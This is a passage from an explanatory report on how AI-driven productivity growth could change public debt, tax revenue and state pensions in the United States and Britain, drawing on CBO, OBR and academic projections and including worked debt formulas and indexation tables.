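There is still a reasonable case for counting the dividend. Some people think benefits should guarantee a minimum standard of living and need not keep pace with average incomes. Many retirees own shares, which an AI boom would make more valuable. Taxpayers made richer by growth could also pay a larger share of their income in tax and still be better off. But the median American's real income has risen more than 50% in half a century, and the public still has little appetite for tax increases or benefit cuts.

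If Congress kept non-interest spending at its baseline share of GDP, about 9 of the 39 points would remain. If it also gave back the extra revenue, 7 would remain, and those depend on how far interest rates rise. The other 30 points would require no new laws, but Congress would have to let non-interest spending fall below its baseline share of GDP for thirty years, and it has usually raised spending as the economy grew.

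In October 2026, the CBO's director said that steadying the debt through growth alone would take growth of 5% to 6% a year, which he called "probably not plausible". Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*, compares this with the 3% that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has in mind. The director's alternatives were changes to revenue and spending, which he described as "inherently political choices".

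### The same question in Britain

In the OBR's July 2026 baseline, public debt rises from 95% of GDP in 2030–31 to about 300% in 2075–76, mainly because an ageing population needs more health care and pensions. In its scenario with TFP growth 0.3 percentage points faster, debt reaches about 180% by 2075–76 and starts rising steeply nearly twenty years later than in the baseline.

That result depends on three assumptions. Public sector pay, pensions and welfare payments rise with average earnings, public investment rises with GDP, and all other spending stays at the same real level as in the baseline, although the economy ends up almost 17% larger. By 2075–76 this lowers annual spending before interest by 5% of GDP, but the government still runs a primary deficit of 2.3% of GDP.

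When the OBR reran the scenario with primary spending at the same share of GDP as in the baseline, almost all of the improvement disappeared. The office notes that, outside periods of crisis, British governments have kept spending between roughly 35% and 45% of GDP since the war, even through some decades of very fast growth. It therefore regards the 120 points as an upper bound.

| | United States (Dynan and colleagues) | United Kingdom (OBR) |
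|---|---|---|
| Extra TFP growth a year | 0.5 points, in businesses outside farming | 0.3 points |
| Debt ratio in the baseline | 101% in 2026, 175% in 2056 | 95% in 2030–31, about 300% in 2075–76 |
| Debt ratio with faster growth | 136% | About 180% |
| Interest rates | Rise by roughly the extra TFP growth | Do not change |
| Tax thresholds | Mostly rise with prices | Rise with earnings |
| Gain left if spending keeps its share of GDP | About 9 points | Very little |

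The British figure is three times the American one, although the extra growth is slightly smaller. The British projection runs about fifteen years longer, and over that time each pound not borrowed saves interest, and then interest on that interest. The OBR also holds interest rates constant in its productivity scenario, although faster growth tends to raise them and a smaller debt tends to lower them. In the OBR's model of households at different ages, interest rates would be 2.2 points higher with debt at 300% of GDP than with debt at today's level.

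The small gain that remains in the second run comes entirely from growth outpacing a fixed interest rate. If interest rates rose as much as growth did, that gain would disappear too.

Britain and America also define unchanged policy differently, and the choice of definition matters as much as growth does. Because the OBR's baseline raises tax thresholds with earnings, faster growth brings in no extra revenue as a share of GDP. If thresholds rose only with prices for fifty years, debt in 2075–76 would be about half the baseline figure, a larger reduction than faster TFP growth would bring. A full-time worker on the minimum wage would also become a higher-rate taxpayer in the late 2060s.

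In these projections, slow growth harms the public finances more than fast growth helps them, partly because the OBR tests a bigger change in the slow case. If TFP grew by 0.2% a year, as it has since 2009, the economy would be 35% smaller by 2075–76 than in the baseline, and debt would rise almost two and a half times as fast. The OBR describes this as an edge case, and it assumes that governments don't trim their spending plans when revenue disappoints. If governments cut spending when growth is weak, just as they may spend the windfall when it is strong, debt would rise less than projected, though cutting a budget is harder than raising one.

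### The next five years

The budget gain from faster growth looks larger and more dependable over a single parliament. Faster growth raises tax revenue at once, but most spending does not rise in response because Britain's departments have cash limits for the next few years. The freeze on income tax thresholds until 2030–31 adds to the gain.

According to the OBR's October 2026 forecast, if nominal GDP grew a tenth of a point more slowly each year from 2027–28, the current budget, which excludes investment, would be £5 billion worse in 2029–30 and £9 billion worse in 2031–32. An interest rate a full point higher would cost £13 billion and £16 billion in those years. A tenth of a point on interest rates would therefore cost under £2 billion in 2031–32. Within five years, growth affects the budget far more than an equal change in rates, because most of the debt would still carry the old rate.

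The OBR calculated in November 2025 that productivity growth half a percentage point faster than forecast would lower borrowing by about £50 billion in 2030–31, and half a point slower would raise it by about £40 billion. It repeated those figures in October. Either change is more than twice the £15 billion margin on the government's 2029–30 target.

A shortfall of 0.3 points a year in nominal growth would use up that £15 billion margin. The forecast already assumes that AI will add 0.2 points a year to productivity growth by the medium term. Without that boost, the margin could shrink by up to £10 billion. The OBR cites estimates of AI's effect that range from under 0.2 to 0.8 points a year. At the same sensitivity, that range is worth about £30 billion in the target year, twice the margin.

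So the British government has in effect already spent a small AI dividend, and there would be many demands on a larger one. After 2028–29, its spending assumptions imply real cuts of 2.6% a year for departments without a specific commitment such as those for health, defence and schools. Keeping those departments' budgets level in real terms would cost £11 billion in 2031–32, more than the £9 billion that an extra tenth of a point of growth would bring in by then.

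### Extra growth of 0.1, 1, 5 and 20 points

The debt formula can be used across the whole range of forecasts. If debt starts at 101% of GDP, nominal growth and the average interest rate on the debt are both 4%, and the primary deficit is 2% of GDP every year, the debt ratio reaches 121% after ten years. These assumptions are round numbers close to the CBO's, and the CBO projects a ratio of 120% for 2036.

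Now let growth be one point faster, with the interest rate unchanged. In the first year:

101 × 1.04 / 1.05 + 2 ≈ 102

Without the extra growth, the answer would be 103%. Repeating the step ten times gives 111%. The calculation holds the primary deficit at 2% of GDP, so taxes and spending both grow with the economy. It therefore leaves out the part of the dividend that comes from spending restraint.

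Interest rates can rise with growth. The third column of the table below assumes they don't. In the fourth, the rate on new bonds rises by as much as growth does, but the government pays it on only a tenth of its debt in the first year, two tenths in the second and so on. The last column applies the higher rate to the whole debt at once.

| Extra growth a year, in points | Size of the economy after ten years, compared with no extra growth | Debt ratio: interest stays at 4% | Debt ratio: interest catches up over ten years | Debt ratio: interest rises at once |
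|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same | 121% | 121% | 121% |
| 0.1 | 1% larger | 120% | 121% | 121% |
| 1 | 10% larger | 111% | 117% | 121% |
| 5 | 60% larger | 79% | 101% | 121% |
| 20 | Nearly six times as large | 28% | 64% | 121% |

The last column never changes because the extra growth in the formula's denominator cancels the extra interest in its numerator. The debt ratio then rises each year only by the primary deficit. When interest rates rise as much as growth does, the only gain left for the budget is the money a government decides not to spend.

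The column in which interest catches up slowly shows what a treasury would gain before its interest costs fully adjust. With five extra points of growth, the debt ratio ends the decade where it began. With twenty, it falls to about 61% in the seventh year before it starts to rise. The gain is worth having, but it happens only once, because by the tenth year the government is paying the new rate on all its debt and the ratio is again rising by two points a year.

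An extra tenth of a point of annual growth changes the debt ratio by about one point at most over ten years, which is too little to plan around. One extra point is a realistic case to calculate because it isn't far beyond what budget models have tested. Dynan and colleagues' fastest scenario adds one point a year to TFP growth.

The method is less reliable for five extra points of growth, though the debt arithmetic has a precedent. Between the late 1940s and the end of the 1970s, Britain's nominal growth exceeded the interest rate on its debt by so much that the government could have run an average primary deficit of 5% of GDP without the debt ratio rising. Much of that growth was inflation. An economy growing five points faster in real terms would differ more from today's, so assuming that taxes and spending keep their shares of GDP would be a guess.

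With twenty points of extra growth, the formula still holds as bookkeeping, but its inputs become unlikely. If interest stayed at 4% while the economy grew by 24% a year, the gap between them would be twice as wide as the one Britain reached in the inflation of the mid-1970s, and lenders would have little reason to accept 4%. If the rate rose to 24% at once, interest would come to about 19.5% of GDP in the first year, more than the 17.5% of GDP that the federal government collects in revenue. The table's steady 121% for that case depends on lenders continuing to finance a government in that position.

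The convention of unchanged policy also fails, because no legislature would leave its budget untouched while spending fell sharply as a share of GDP. If non-interest spending, now about a fifth of GDP, followed its baseline path, one extra point of annual growth would reduce it to about 18% of GDP after ten years. Five extra points would reduce it to 12.5%, and twenty to about 3.5%, which is less than the federal government now spends on discretionary programmes alone.

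This kind of extrapolation is therefore reasonable only up to one or two extra points of growth a year. Beyond that, a treasury can still use the formula to see which assumptions its debt depends on, but it should not put the resulting ratio into a plan. The table also assumes that tax revenue keeps its share of GDP. That assumption could fail at much lower rates of growth if AI moved income from wages to profits, which most governments tax more lightly.

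## Who receives the income, and what that does to taxes and spending

Governments tax wages and profits at different rates, so two economies that grow equally fast can yield quite different amounts of tax. They can also need different amounts of public spending, because people who lose their wages claim benefits even when shareholders are getting richer.

### Why a pound of profit yields less tax than a pound of pay

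In simplified form:

tax as a share of GDP = wage share × tax rate on wages + profit share × tax rate on profits + other taxes

The OBR puts the average British tax rate on wages and salaries at 46%, counting income tax and National Insurance, the payroll tax. It puts the rate on profits at 27%, counting corporation tax and capital gains tax. Each pound that moves from pay to profit therefore costs the Treasury 19p, even if GDP stays the same.

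In July 2026 the OBR used these rates to test what AI could do to tax receipts, assuming that wages and salaries would fall from 40% of GDP in 2030–31 to 20% in 2075–76 while GDP followed the baseline. Taxing the 20% of GDP no longer paid as wages at 27% instead of 46% would reduce receipts by 3.8% of GDP, from about 38% to under 35%. The Treasury would then need an economy about 11% larger to collect the same amount in pounds. In the OBR's scenario of faster productivity growth, annual spending before interest ends up 5% of GDP lower, and the revenue lost by halving the wage share would offset three quarters of that saving.

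Such a fall would depart from recent history. On a broader measure than wages and salaries, labour has received around 55% of British GDP since the mid-1980s, even as computers and the internet spread. The OBR follows Acemoglu's account of how AI could change this. Where AI does work that people used to do, most of the income goes to the owners of the AI. Where it makes workers more productive, their pay rises, but so does the return on capital, so labour's share could rise or fall. New kinds of work raise labour's share if they need many people. The OBR estimates that within ten years AI could substitute for about 10% of the British workforce and complement another 30%. A halving of the wage share is among the largest falls in the scenarios economists have published.

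The OBR's calculation also assumes that existing taxes would apply to the extra profits, but some of those profits might arise offshore. On the other hand, it leaves out spending. Public sector pay and most benefits rise with average earnings in the baseline, so if wages lagged far behind GDP, this spending would too. That would offset part of the lost revenue, provided ministers were willing to let the incomes of nurses and benefit claimants fall so far behind the rest of the economy.

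About three quarters of American federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). Payroll taxes bring in about 36% of revenue and individual income taxes about 49%, and only about a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income.

The top federal rate on wages is 37%, against 21% on corporate profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains. A shareholder who sold as soon as the company earned a profit would lose about 40% of that profit to the two taxes combined. Few shareholders pay that much, because they owe capital gains tax only when they sell, and their heirs owe nothing on gains from before the inheritance. Retirement accounts and charitable endowments, which receive favourable tax treatment, also hold much of the country's capital.

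Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* reports estimates from the Budget Lab at Yale, which models tax and spending policy. In a scenario with growth of 3.3% a year and a falling labour share of income, federal revenue in 2030 was $216 billion higher than without the AI boom. That is about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that the CBO projects for that year. In a scenario where AI raised growth only slightly, revenue barely changed.

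The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, doubts that labour's share of income will fall far enough to matter. ITIF (2026) calculates that the share would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in a single year to push federal revenue below the previous year's level. Over the past 73 years it has fallen by an average of 0.1% a year. This is a good argument against a sudden collapse of the tax base, but it does little to rule out budget trouble, because federal spending also grows every year. A slower shift could still reduce revenue as a share of GDP, which affects the debt ratio, even while revenue rose in dollars.

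### The same growth with different winners

Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra half point of productivity growth would lower the American debt ratio by 39 points, assuming everyone gains in proportion to their current income. Their other scenarios distribute the gains differently.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year | Workers who lose their place in the labour market | Who receives the extra income | Debt in 2056, against 175% of GDP in the baseline |
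|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 136% |
| Unequal growth | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth, as wages and profits | 126% |
| Job losses | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth, as wages and profits | 126% |
| Profits only | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 126% |
| Profits only, changed so that wages share the gain | 1 point | 6% | The top fifth, as wages and profits | 81% |

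Unequal growth improves the budget more than shared growth does, because the federal income tax is progressive. American households pay 20.6% of their income in federal tax on average, and the top fifth pay 25.9%. Each $100 of extra income therefore yields $5.30 more in tax if it all goes to the top fifth than if all households share it proportionally. Two effects reduce this gain. Social Security tax applies only up to a maximum salary, so much of the extra pay at the top is exempt. Fewer families also earn their way out of Medicaid, so Dynan and colleagues reduce the Medicaid saving by a third. The debt ratio still ends 49 points below the baseline with unequal growth, compared with 39 points with shared growth.

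The extra ten points depend on Congress doing nothing for the other four fifths of households, whose incomes are no higher than they would have been without AI. History is no clear guide to what Congress would do. In some years it expanded health insurance for people on low incomes and raised tax credits, but in 2017 and 2025 it passed large tax cuts that widened inequality. Either kind of law would reduce the gain.

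The profits-only scenario has twice as much extra productivity growth. GDP is 9% larger than in the baseline after ten years, 21% after twenty and 35% after thirty. Yet debt falls by the same 49 points, because Dynan and colleagues apply a tax rate of 15% to the extra income instead of 25.9%.

They build the 15% in steps. The CBO estimates that federal tax takes about 6% of the return on new equipment and 21% of the return on new buildings, if the investment earns just enough to be worth making. Dynan and colleagues use 10% as a rough average. Profits above that level, and income from assets that people already own, face higher rates. Corporation tax takes 21%, and capital gains tax takes about 9% of what is left once the authors allow for delayed sales and inheritance. Together these come to 28%:

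1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.28

They assume that AI's profits are split evenly between the two groups, which gives 19%, and then lower this to 15% to account for tax evasion. The even split is a guess. If AI profits came mainly from a few dominant companies earning far more than they needed to justify their investment, the rate would be closer to 28%.

If wages shared in the gain, the 25.9% rate would apply and debt would fall by 94 points, to below its present share of GDP. The 45-point difference comes from the tax rate alone. The Urban-Brookings Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* concludes from this that how the United States taxes capital in general matters more for the debt than whether it adds a special tax on AI.

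The tax rate also determines where the 49 points come from. Federal revenue reaches 18.8% of GDP in 2056 in the CBO's baseline. If GDP were 35% larger and the government took 15% of the addition, revenue would be about 17.8% of the larger GDP. If it took 25.9%, revenue would be about 20.6%. In the profits-only scenario, then, revenue probably falls relative to GDP, and the improvement has to come from spending growing more slowly than the economy and from old debt shrinking relative to GDP. If Congress let non-interest spending keep its baseline share of GDP, little or none of the 49 points would be left.

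A stock market boom could produce much more revenue than a steady 15% rate implies, at least for a while. *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) describes earlier Brookings research which found that the internet boom of the 1990s raised annual federal revenue by 2.2% of GDP, with capital gains tax the biggest contributor. The extra revenue had disappeared within a decade. During such a surge, a treasury would have trouble telling whether the increase would last.

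### What displaced workers cost

Dynan and colleagues' job-loss scenario puts about 3 million Americans out of work at any one time. By comparison, competition from Chinese imports destroyed between 1.5 and 2 million manufacturing jobs from 2000 to 2007. The debt ratio in this scenario is the same as in the unequal-growth scenario because Dynan and colleagues assume that other workers make up the lost output, and they do not count the extra benefits that people without jobs would claim.

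Ben Harris, Neil Mehrotra and William Overcash include these costs in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*. They simulate four versions of an AI boom over ten years: a broad productivity gain like those of the past, one that disrupts the labour market, one centred on health, and a combination of all three. A once-in-a-generation broad gain would cut the annual deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. A cut of that size would be worth around $2 trillion in 2036, so the $2.2 trillion saving quoted in press reports is for a single year, whereas the CBO's $6 trillion estimate of the cost of higher interest rates covers ten years.

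Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash find that five side effects of AI could offset more than half of the saving. Bove gives figures for four of them.

| Side effect | How it costs the government money | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lives | More people draw Social Security and Medicare | 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036 |
| Fewer workers | Less income tax and payroll tax, more claims for food assistance and disability benefits | 6 million fewer people working by 2036 |
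| Income moves from wages to capital | A lower average tax rate | No separate figure |
| Higher interest rates | Dearer borrowing | About $60 billion by 2036 |
| An AI arms race | More defence spending | Over $350 billion across the decade |

Interest and defence are small compared with a loss of more than $1 trillion a year. Longer lives cost more, but if each of the 3 million extra retired people received $42,000 a year in benefits, the total would be about $126 billion. Most of the loss would then have to come from people leaving work and from the lighter tax on the income that replaces their wages. These effects are also the hardest to forecast. The model's results depend more on GDP growth than on any other assumption.

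The Budget Lab at Yale reached a similar result in an earlier exercise that Axios described in May 2026. Its baseline puts federal debt at 118% of GDP in 2035. If productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years and everyone stays in work, debt is 100.3%. If many people leave the labour force and each receives $5,500 a year, about what unemployment benefits pay now, debt is 108%. If they each receive $42,000, the average value of retirement benefits, debt is 112%.

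So generous support costs about four points of GDP over the decade, and people not working costs nearly eight, even with meagre support. In the Yale economists' simple model, much of what those people would have produced is lost. In the profits-only scenario, Dynan and colleagues assume that machines produce it instead. If AI can do the work of the people it displaces, GDP holds up and the government's problem is taxing the owners. If companies cut jobs faster than AI takes over the work, GDP is lower as well.

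ITIF expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations, as workers did in earlier waves of technological change. But Dynan and colleagues cite research on American telephone operators, whose jobs disappeared when companies installed mechanical switches. Ten years later, many of them were in lower-paid work or had stopped working. In places that lost jobs to Chinese imports, employment often recovered, but almost entirely because new people arrived or entered the workforce. A country's labour share can therefore stay stable while its government supports a generation of people who did not find equivalent work.

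Rising wages can strain the budget too. Debt Dispatch's *AI-Driven Productivity Gains Would Worsen the Fiscal Outlook, Without Health Care Reform* describes a working paper by Mark Warshawsky of the American Enterprise Institute, who models federal finances together with health spending. He finds that faster productivity growth makes the budget worse, because an ageing country is short of workers and health care becomes more expensive as hospitals match pay in other industries. Dynan and colleagues follow the CBO in assuming that Medicare spending stays unchanged for the first ten years, so their analysis excludes this effect. Warshawsky's result would weaken if AI made health care itself more productive. Administration accounts for about a quarter of American health spending, and much of it is the kind of paperwork that language models can do.

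### Whether to tax something else

If wages shrink as a share of income, a government can try to tax profits more heavily or look for another tax base. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, argue for shifting taxation first to consumption and only much later to capital.

A government cannot collect more in labour taxes than workers earn, and it collects less than that because very high tax rates discourage work. If the most it can raise is 60% of wages, labour taxes can bring in at most 33% of output when wages are 55% of output, and at most 6% when wages are 10%. As capital's share of income approaches 100%, the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of output approaches zero, whatever rate the government sets.

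People still spend money in such an economy, so the government can tax consumption. Economists like this tax because a constant rate does not penalise saving. Under a 25% tax on spending, someone with £100 and an investment that earns 5% a year can buy £80 of goods today or £84 next year, so waiting still earns her 5%. Under a 25% tax on the investment return instead, she would have £103.75 next year, so waiting would earn her 3.75% and she would have less reason to invest. A constant consumption tax works like a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth.

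Korinek and Lockwood therefore approve of taxes on AI services that households buy, such as a fee on chatbot use, and oppose taxes on robots or computing power while people remain the economy's main consumers. They make an exception for economic rents, which are returns above the minimum needed to make an investment worthwhile. Taxing rents doesn't discourage investment, although tax authorities struggle to tell a rent from a reward for taking risk. Korinek holds an unpaid position on the economic advisory council of Anthropic, and AI companies would benefit from the advice to leave their machines untaxed. But the argument comes from mainstream tax theory, and many tax economists accept it for all kinds of capital.

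Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest most of what they earn. Human consumption would then be too small a part of the economy for a tax on it to raise enough. They compare taxing AI capital to harvesting a forest, since taking more now leaves less to grow. The right amount depends on how much people prefer income now to income later. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%.

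Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so a flat consumption tax falls hardest on them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes this as a serious drawback where a few people own most of the capital. Korinek and Lockwood reply that a government can tax consumption progressively, by charging rising rates on income minus savings, and pay out the proceeds as equal cash transfers.

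The advice not to tax AI capital for now is also in doubt. According to *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual ones, and that point may come soon. Dynan and colleagues say that higher taxes on capital would raise substantial revenue if most of the gains went to owners of capital, but would also reduce investment, and that owners could move capital abroad unless countries acted together.

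A consumption tax can delay revenue, a drawback that the theory tends to obscure. Owners of capital save much of their income and pay no consumption tax on it until they spend it. The government may receive what it is owed over their lifetimes, but in the meantime it has to borrow, at interest rates that an AI boom may have raised.

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School argues that moving to consumption taxes would be easier than helping people who lose their work. Most rich countries already have a value added tax, and tax relief on savings makes the American income tax resemble a consumption tax for most households. Weinzierl also defends taxes on capital. He argues that governments tax dividends and profits, despite the theory against doing so, because a tax system has to make the economic order seem legitimate, and that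 this would matter more if a small group owned the machines that did most of the work.

### When few people earn wages

If growth reaches the top of the forecast range, today's American debt would matter much less, since it would be only 17% of GDP in an economy six times as large. The more urgent problem would be that many working-age people might lose their wages, which are the main source of income for most of them.

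Existing programmes are not suited to long-term job loss. American unemployment insurance generally pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Employers provide much of the country's health insurance, and Social Security benefits depend on a record of earnings. A government would have to support people for decades, starting when they lost their jobs, possibly years before the extra growth produced much tax revenue.

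Korinek and Lockwood favour a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Weinzierl expects it to do little for a society where not working has become normal. He would rather subsidise work through large negative tax rates, including work that nobody pays for today. In one survey that Dynan and colleagues cite, 39% of Americans preferred guaranteed public jobs and 31% a universal payment if machines did almost all paid work. In the 1930s two federal public jobs programmes in the United States each employed about 3 million people, in a labour force of about 50 million. Construction now needs more skill and equipment than it did then, so Dynan and colleagues suggest jobs caring for children and older people instead.

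Paying every American $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion, or about 16% of today's GDP. If the payment rose only with prices, it would cost about 13% of GDP after ten years of ordinary growth. With five extra percentage points of growth a year it would cost 8%, and with twenty extra points a little over 2%.

Even a badly designed tax system could pay for that. If wages had almost disappeared and the government collected only 15% of GDP, compared with 17.5% today, that revenue would come from an economy about six times as large as it would have been without AI. The calculation makes an optimistic assumption about how much tax the government could collect from companies that reinvest nearly everything and could move abroad. It also assumes that people without wages would accept an income at the present poverty line while the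 average rose sixfold. If the payment rose in line with GDP instead, it would still cost about 16% of GDP, more than the government would collect.

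## What faster or slower growth does to pensions

As an economy grows, a benefit that rises only with prices costs a smaller share of GDP, but one that rises with GDP does not. Indexation is the rule that determines whether a state pension rises automatically with prices, wages or GDP. One rule usually sets a worker's first pension, and another sets the yearly rises after that.

Most state pensions are pay-as-you-go, meaning that this year's workers pay for this year's pensioners:

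cost of pensions as a share of wages = pensioners per worker × average pension as a share of the average wage

Pension costs as a share of wages equal the number of pensioners per worker times the average pension as a share of the average wage, a formula that does not include the growth rate. With one pensioner for every three workers and an average pension of 36% of the average wage, pensions cost 12% of wages, whether the country is rich or poor. If ageing leaves two workers for each pensioner, the cost rises to 18%. Faster growth can reduce this share only if pensions fall behind wages, which depends on how pensions are indexed.

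### A pensioner after twenty years of faster growth

In the United States, Social Security benefits for new retirees grow with wages, and after retirement each person's benefit rises with prices. Someone on a typical wage who retires at 65 gets about 36% of earlier earnings, according to *Social Security's Financial Outlook* (Munnell 2026), written for a research centre at Boston College. If the average wage is $75,000, that is a pension of $27,000. The programme's Trustees, who report on its finances each year, expect wages to grow about 1.14% a year faster than prices after 2035.

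The table shows what the same starting pension would be worth after twenty years under three indexation rules, as a share of the average wage at that time. Sweden raises pensions by the growth of average income minus 1.6 percentage points, in return for a higher starting pension.

| Extra growth in real wages a year, in points | Average wage after 20 years, in today's prices | Pension rises with prices (United States) | Pension rises with average income minus 1.6 points (Sweden) | Pension rises with wages |
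|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $94,000 | 29% | 26% | 36% |
| 0.1 | $96,000 | 28% | 26% | 36% |
| 1 | $115,000 | 24% | 26% | 36% |
| 5 | $247,000 | 11% | 26% | 36% |
| 20 | $3.5 million | Under 1% | 26% | 36% |

In every growth scenario, the American pensioner's benefit still buys what $27,000 buys today. Someone who retires twenty years later on the same relative wage starts on about $41,000 with one extra point of growth, and about $89,000 with five. Faster growth saves Social Security money through this gap, but the saving depends on voters accepting it. In the five-point case, 85-year-olds would get about a third of what new retirees get.

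The Swedish pensioner's position relative to workers is the same at any rate of growth, but the pension can lose buying power when growth is slow. With no extra growth, it loses about 9% over the twenty years.

### What the Social Security Trustees assume

The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) gives a middle projection, one more favourable to the programme's finances and one less favourable. It also varies one assumption at a time. Its main measure is the 75-year gap, the immediate rise in payroll tax that would pay full benefits until 2100 and leave a year's reserve. The gap is 4.42% of taxable payroll, on top of the present tax rate of 12.4%.

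| | Unfavourable | Middle | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.33% | 1.63% | 1.93% |
| Growth in real wages after 2035 | 0.53% | 1.14% | 1.74% |
| 75-year gap if only wage growth changes | 5.61% | 4.42% | 3.27% |
| Year the combined reserves run out if only wage growth changes | 2034 | 2034 | 2035 |

The Trustees vary wage growth by twice as much as productivity growth because they also vary working hours, the share of pay that goes on benefits such as health insurance, and the difference between two measures of inflation. Each tenth of a point of real wage growth changes the gap by about 0.19 points of payroll. The productivity range alone, 0.3 points either way, therefore changes the gap by nearly 0.6 points in each direction.

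If AI adds a tenth of a point to annual wage growth, the gap falls from 4.42% to about 4.23%. A full extra point would close a little over 40% of it. If the effect stayed proportional, closing the whole gap would take about 2.3 extra points a year for 75 years, far outside the range the Trustees tested.

Faster growth does even less to delay the money running out. The fund that pays retirement benefits is expected to run out in 2032. Payroll tax would then cover 78% of the benefits due, and a typical new pension would drop from 36% of earlier earnings to about 29%. If Congress let that fund draw on the disability fund, the combined reserves would last until 2034. The Social Security Administration expects those reserves to be about $2.4 trillion at the end of 2026, and expects the programme to spend $319 billion more than it receives, excluding interest, in 2027.

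An extra point of wage growth from 2027 would bring in roughly $500 billion more by the end of 2033 and postpone the combined date by about two years. Five extra points would close the yearly shortfall by about 2031. Only growth well above most economists' forecasts would therefore spare Congress a decision in the next few years.

The Trustees may also have counted some of AI's benefit already. The 1.63% annual productivity growth they assume comes from long historical averages, and US productivity grew by only 1.20% a year between 2007 and 2019. The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) finds no consensus on how large AI's effect will be or how long it will last. The agency's actuaries add that a temporary boost would help lift productivity growth from its recent slow pace to the average already assumed. If growth would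 otherwise return to 1.20%, AI would have to add more than 0.4 points a year to reach the rate in the middle projection.

This year the Trustees also raised their productivity assumption for 2025 to 2035 by 0.05 points, to 1.62% a year. The CBO projects 1.3%, including its allowance for AI. The Trustees' changes to their economic assumptions reduced the 75-year gap by 0.10 points. Munnell finds the case for these changes unpersuasive because the actuaries take no side in their own paper on whether productivity will speed up.

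### When wages lag behind GDP

The assumed share of GDP that goes to workers matters more if AI shifts income to owners of capital. Pay and the earnings of the self-employed came to 58.0% of American GDP in 2025, and the Social Security Administration assumes this share will recover to 61.2% by 2035. That recovery accounts for about half a percentage point of the 1.76% yearly growth in real wages that the Trustees expect over the decade.

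If the share stayed at 58%, taxable pay in 2035 would be about 5% lower than projected, and the programme would lose roughly $110 billion that year, on top of the $430 billion shortfall the Trustees already expect. Lower wages would eventually reduce new pensions too, but existing pensions would go on rising with prices. Even the Trustees' less favourable projection has the share rising, to 60.5%, so it leaves out a fall, which is the risk economists most often associate with AI.

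AI could also raise pay mainly above $184,500, the salary above which the payroll tax stops. The Trustees expect 82.5% of earnings to fall under the limit in 2035. If only 81% did, the 75-year gap would widen by 0.2 points, which would cancel the gain from wages growing a tenth of a point faster.

### The British triple lock

When wages are growing healthily, Britain's triple lock simply raises the state pension in line with earnings. It costs more than an earnings link would when earnings growth is weak or erratic, because inflation or the 2.5% minimum then sets the rise. In 2025 the OBR found that the policy was costing about three times as much as first expected, because inflation and earnings had been volatile (BBC, *UK's pension triple lock to cost three times more*).

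In the OBR's July 2026 baseline, which predates the government's plan to change the triple lock, state pension spending rises from 5% of GDP to about 9% by 2075–76. Linking the pension to earnings alone would reduce spending in that year by 1.8% of GDP. An American-style link to prices would reduce it by 5.4% of GDP, more than the projected increase. In a scenario with more volatile inflation and earnings, the triple lock costs another 1.5% of GDP.

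Faster growth would therefore help the British Treasury only up to a limit. An extra tenth of a point would rarely change which of the three measures was highest. With one extra point, earnings growth would be the highest in most years, and the pension would rise only slightly faster than wages. With five extra points, the pension would rise in line with wages. Its cost would then approach the OBR's earnings-linked figure of around 7% of GDP, and further growth would not reduce it unless wages grew more slowly than GDP.

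Slow wage growth makes the triple lock expensive, even if GDP is growing fast. If earnings rose by 1% a year and prices by 2%, the triple lock would raise pensions by 2.5%. After twenty years the pension would be 34% higher relative to wages than at the start. Workers would be paying National Insurance on stagnant pay to support pensions that were rising faster than prices. GDP growth could still make this affordable, but only if the Treasury raised the money by taxing profits or spending.

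### Systems that adjust themselves

Sweden, Germany and Japan have rules that change pensions automatically when the pension system's finances worsen. Sweden credits 16% of a worker's pensionable pay to a notional account, which records the contributions while the money goes to today's pensioners. The balance grows with average income. At retirement the pension agency divides the balance by a number based on life expectancy to get the yearly pension.

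Each year the agency also compares what the system owes with the value of its future contributions and a reserve fund:

balance ratio = (value of future contributions + reserve fund) / pensions owed

If the ratio falls below one, the agency reduces the growth of pensions and accounts until the system recovers. A ratio of 0.97, for example, takes about 3% off that year's indexation.

Faster wage growth barely affects the ratio in Sweden's pension system, since contributions and promises both grow with wages. Job losses do affect it, because promises grow with average income while contributions depend on total income. If AI put 6% of workers out of work and raised pay for the rest, average income could rise while total income stayed the same. The system would then owe more without collecting more. Sweden's brake is therefore well suited to a fall in employment, and pensioners would bear much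 of the cost.

Germany raises pensions in line with gross wages, adjusted by a sustainability factor that passes on to pensioners a quarter of any change in the number of pensioners per contributor. If the number of contributors fell by 6%, the ratio would rise by 6.4% and the factor would take about 1.6 percentage points off the pension increase. Contributors and taxpayers would have to cover the rest of the shortfall.

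Japan capped the contribution rate at 18.3% of pay and lets benefits adjust instead. A rule the government calls the macroeconomic slide reduces the yearly rise in pensions by the percentage fall in the number of contributors, plus 0.3 percentage points for longer lives. New pensions follow wages and older ones follow prices, as in the United States, but if wages fall behind prices, older pensions follow wages too. By law, the rule can't reduce the cash value of a pension, so it works properly only when wages and prices are rising.

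| System | 0.1 extra points of growth | 1 extra point | 5 or more extra points | Wages lag behind GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
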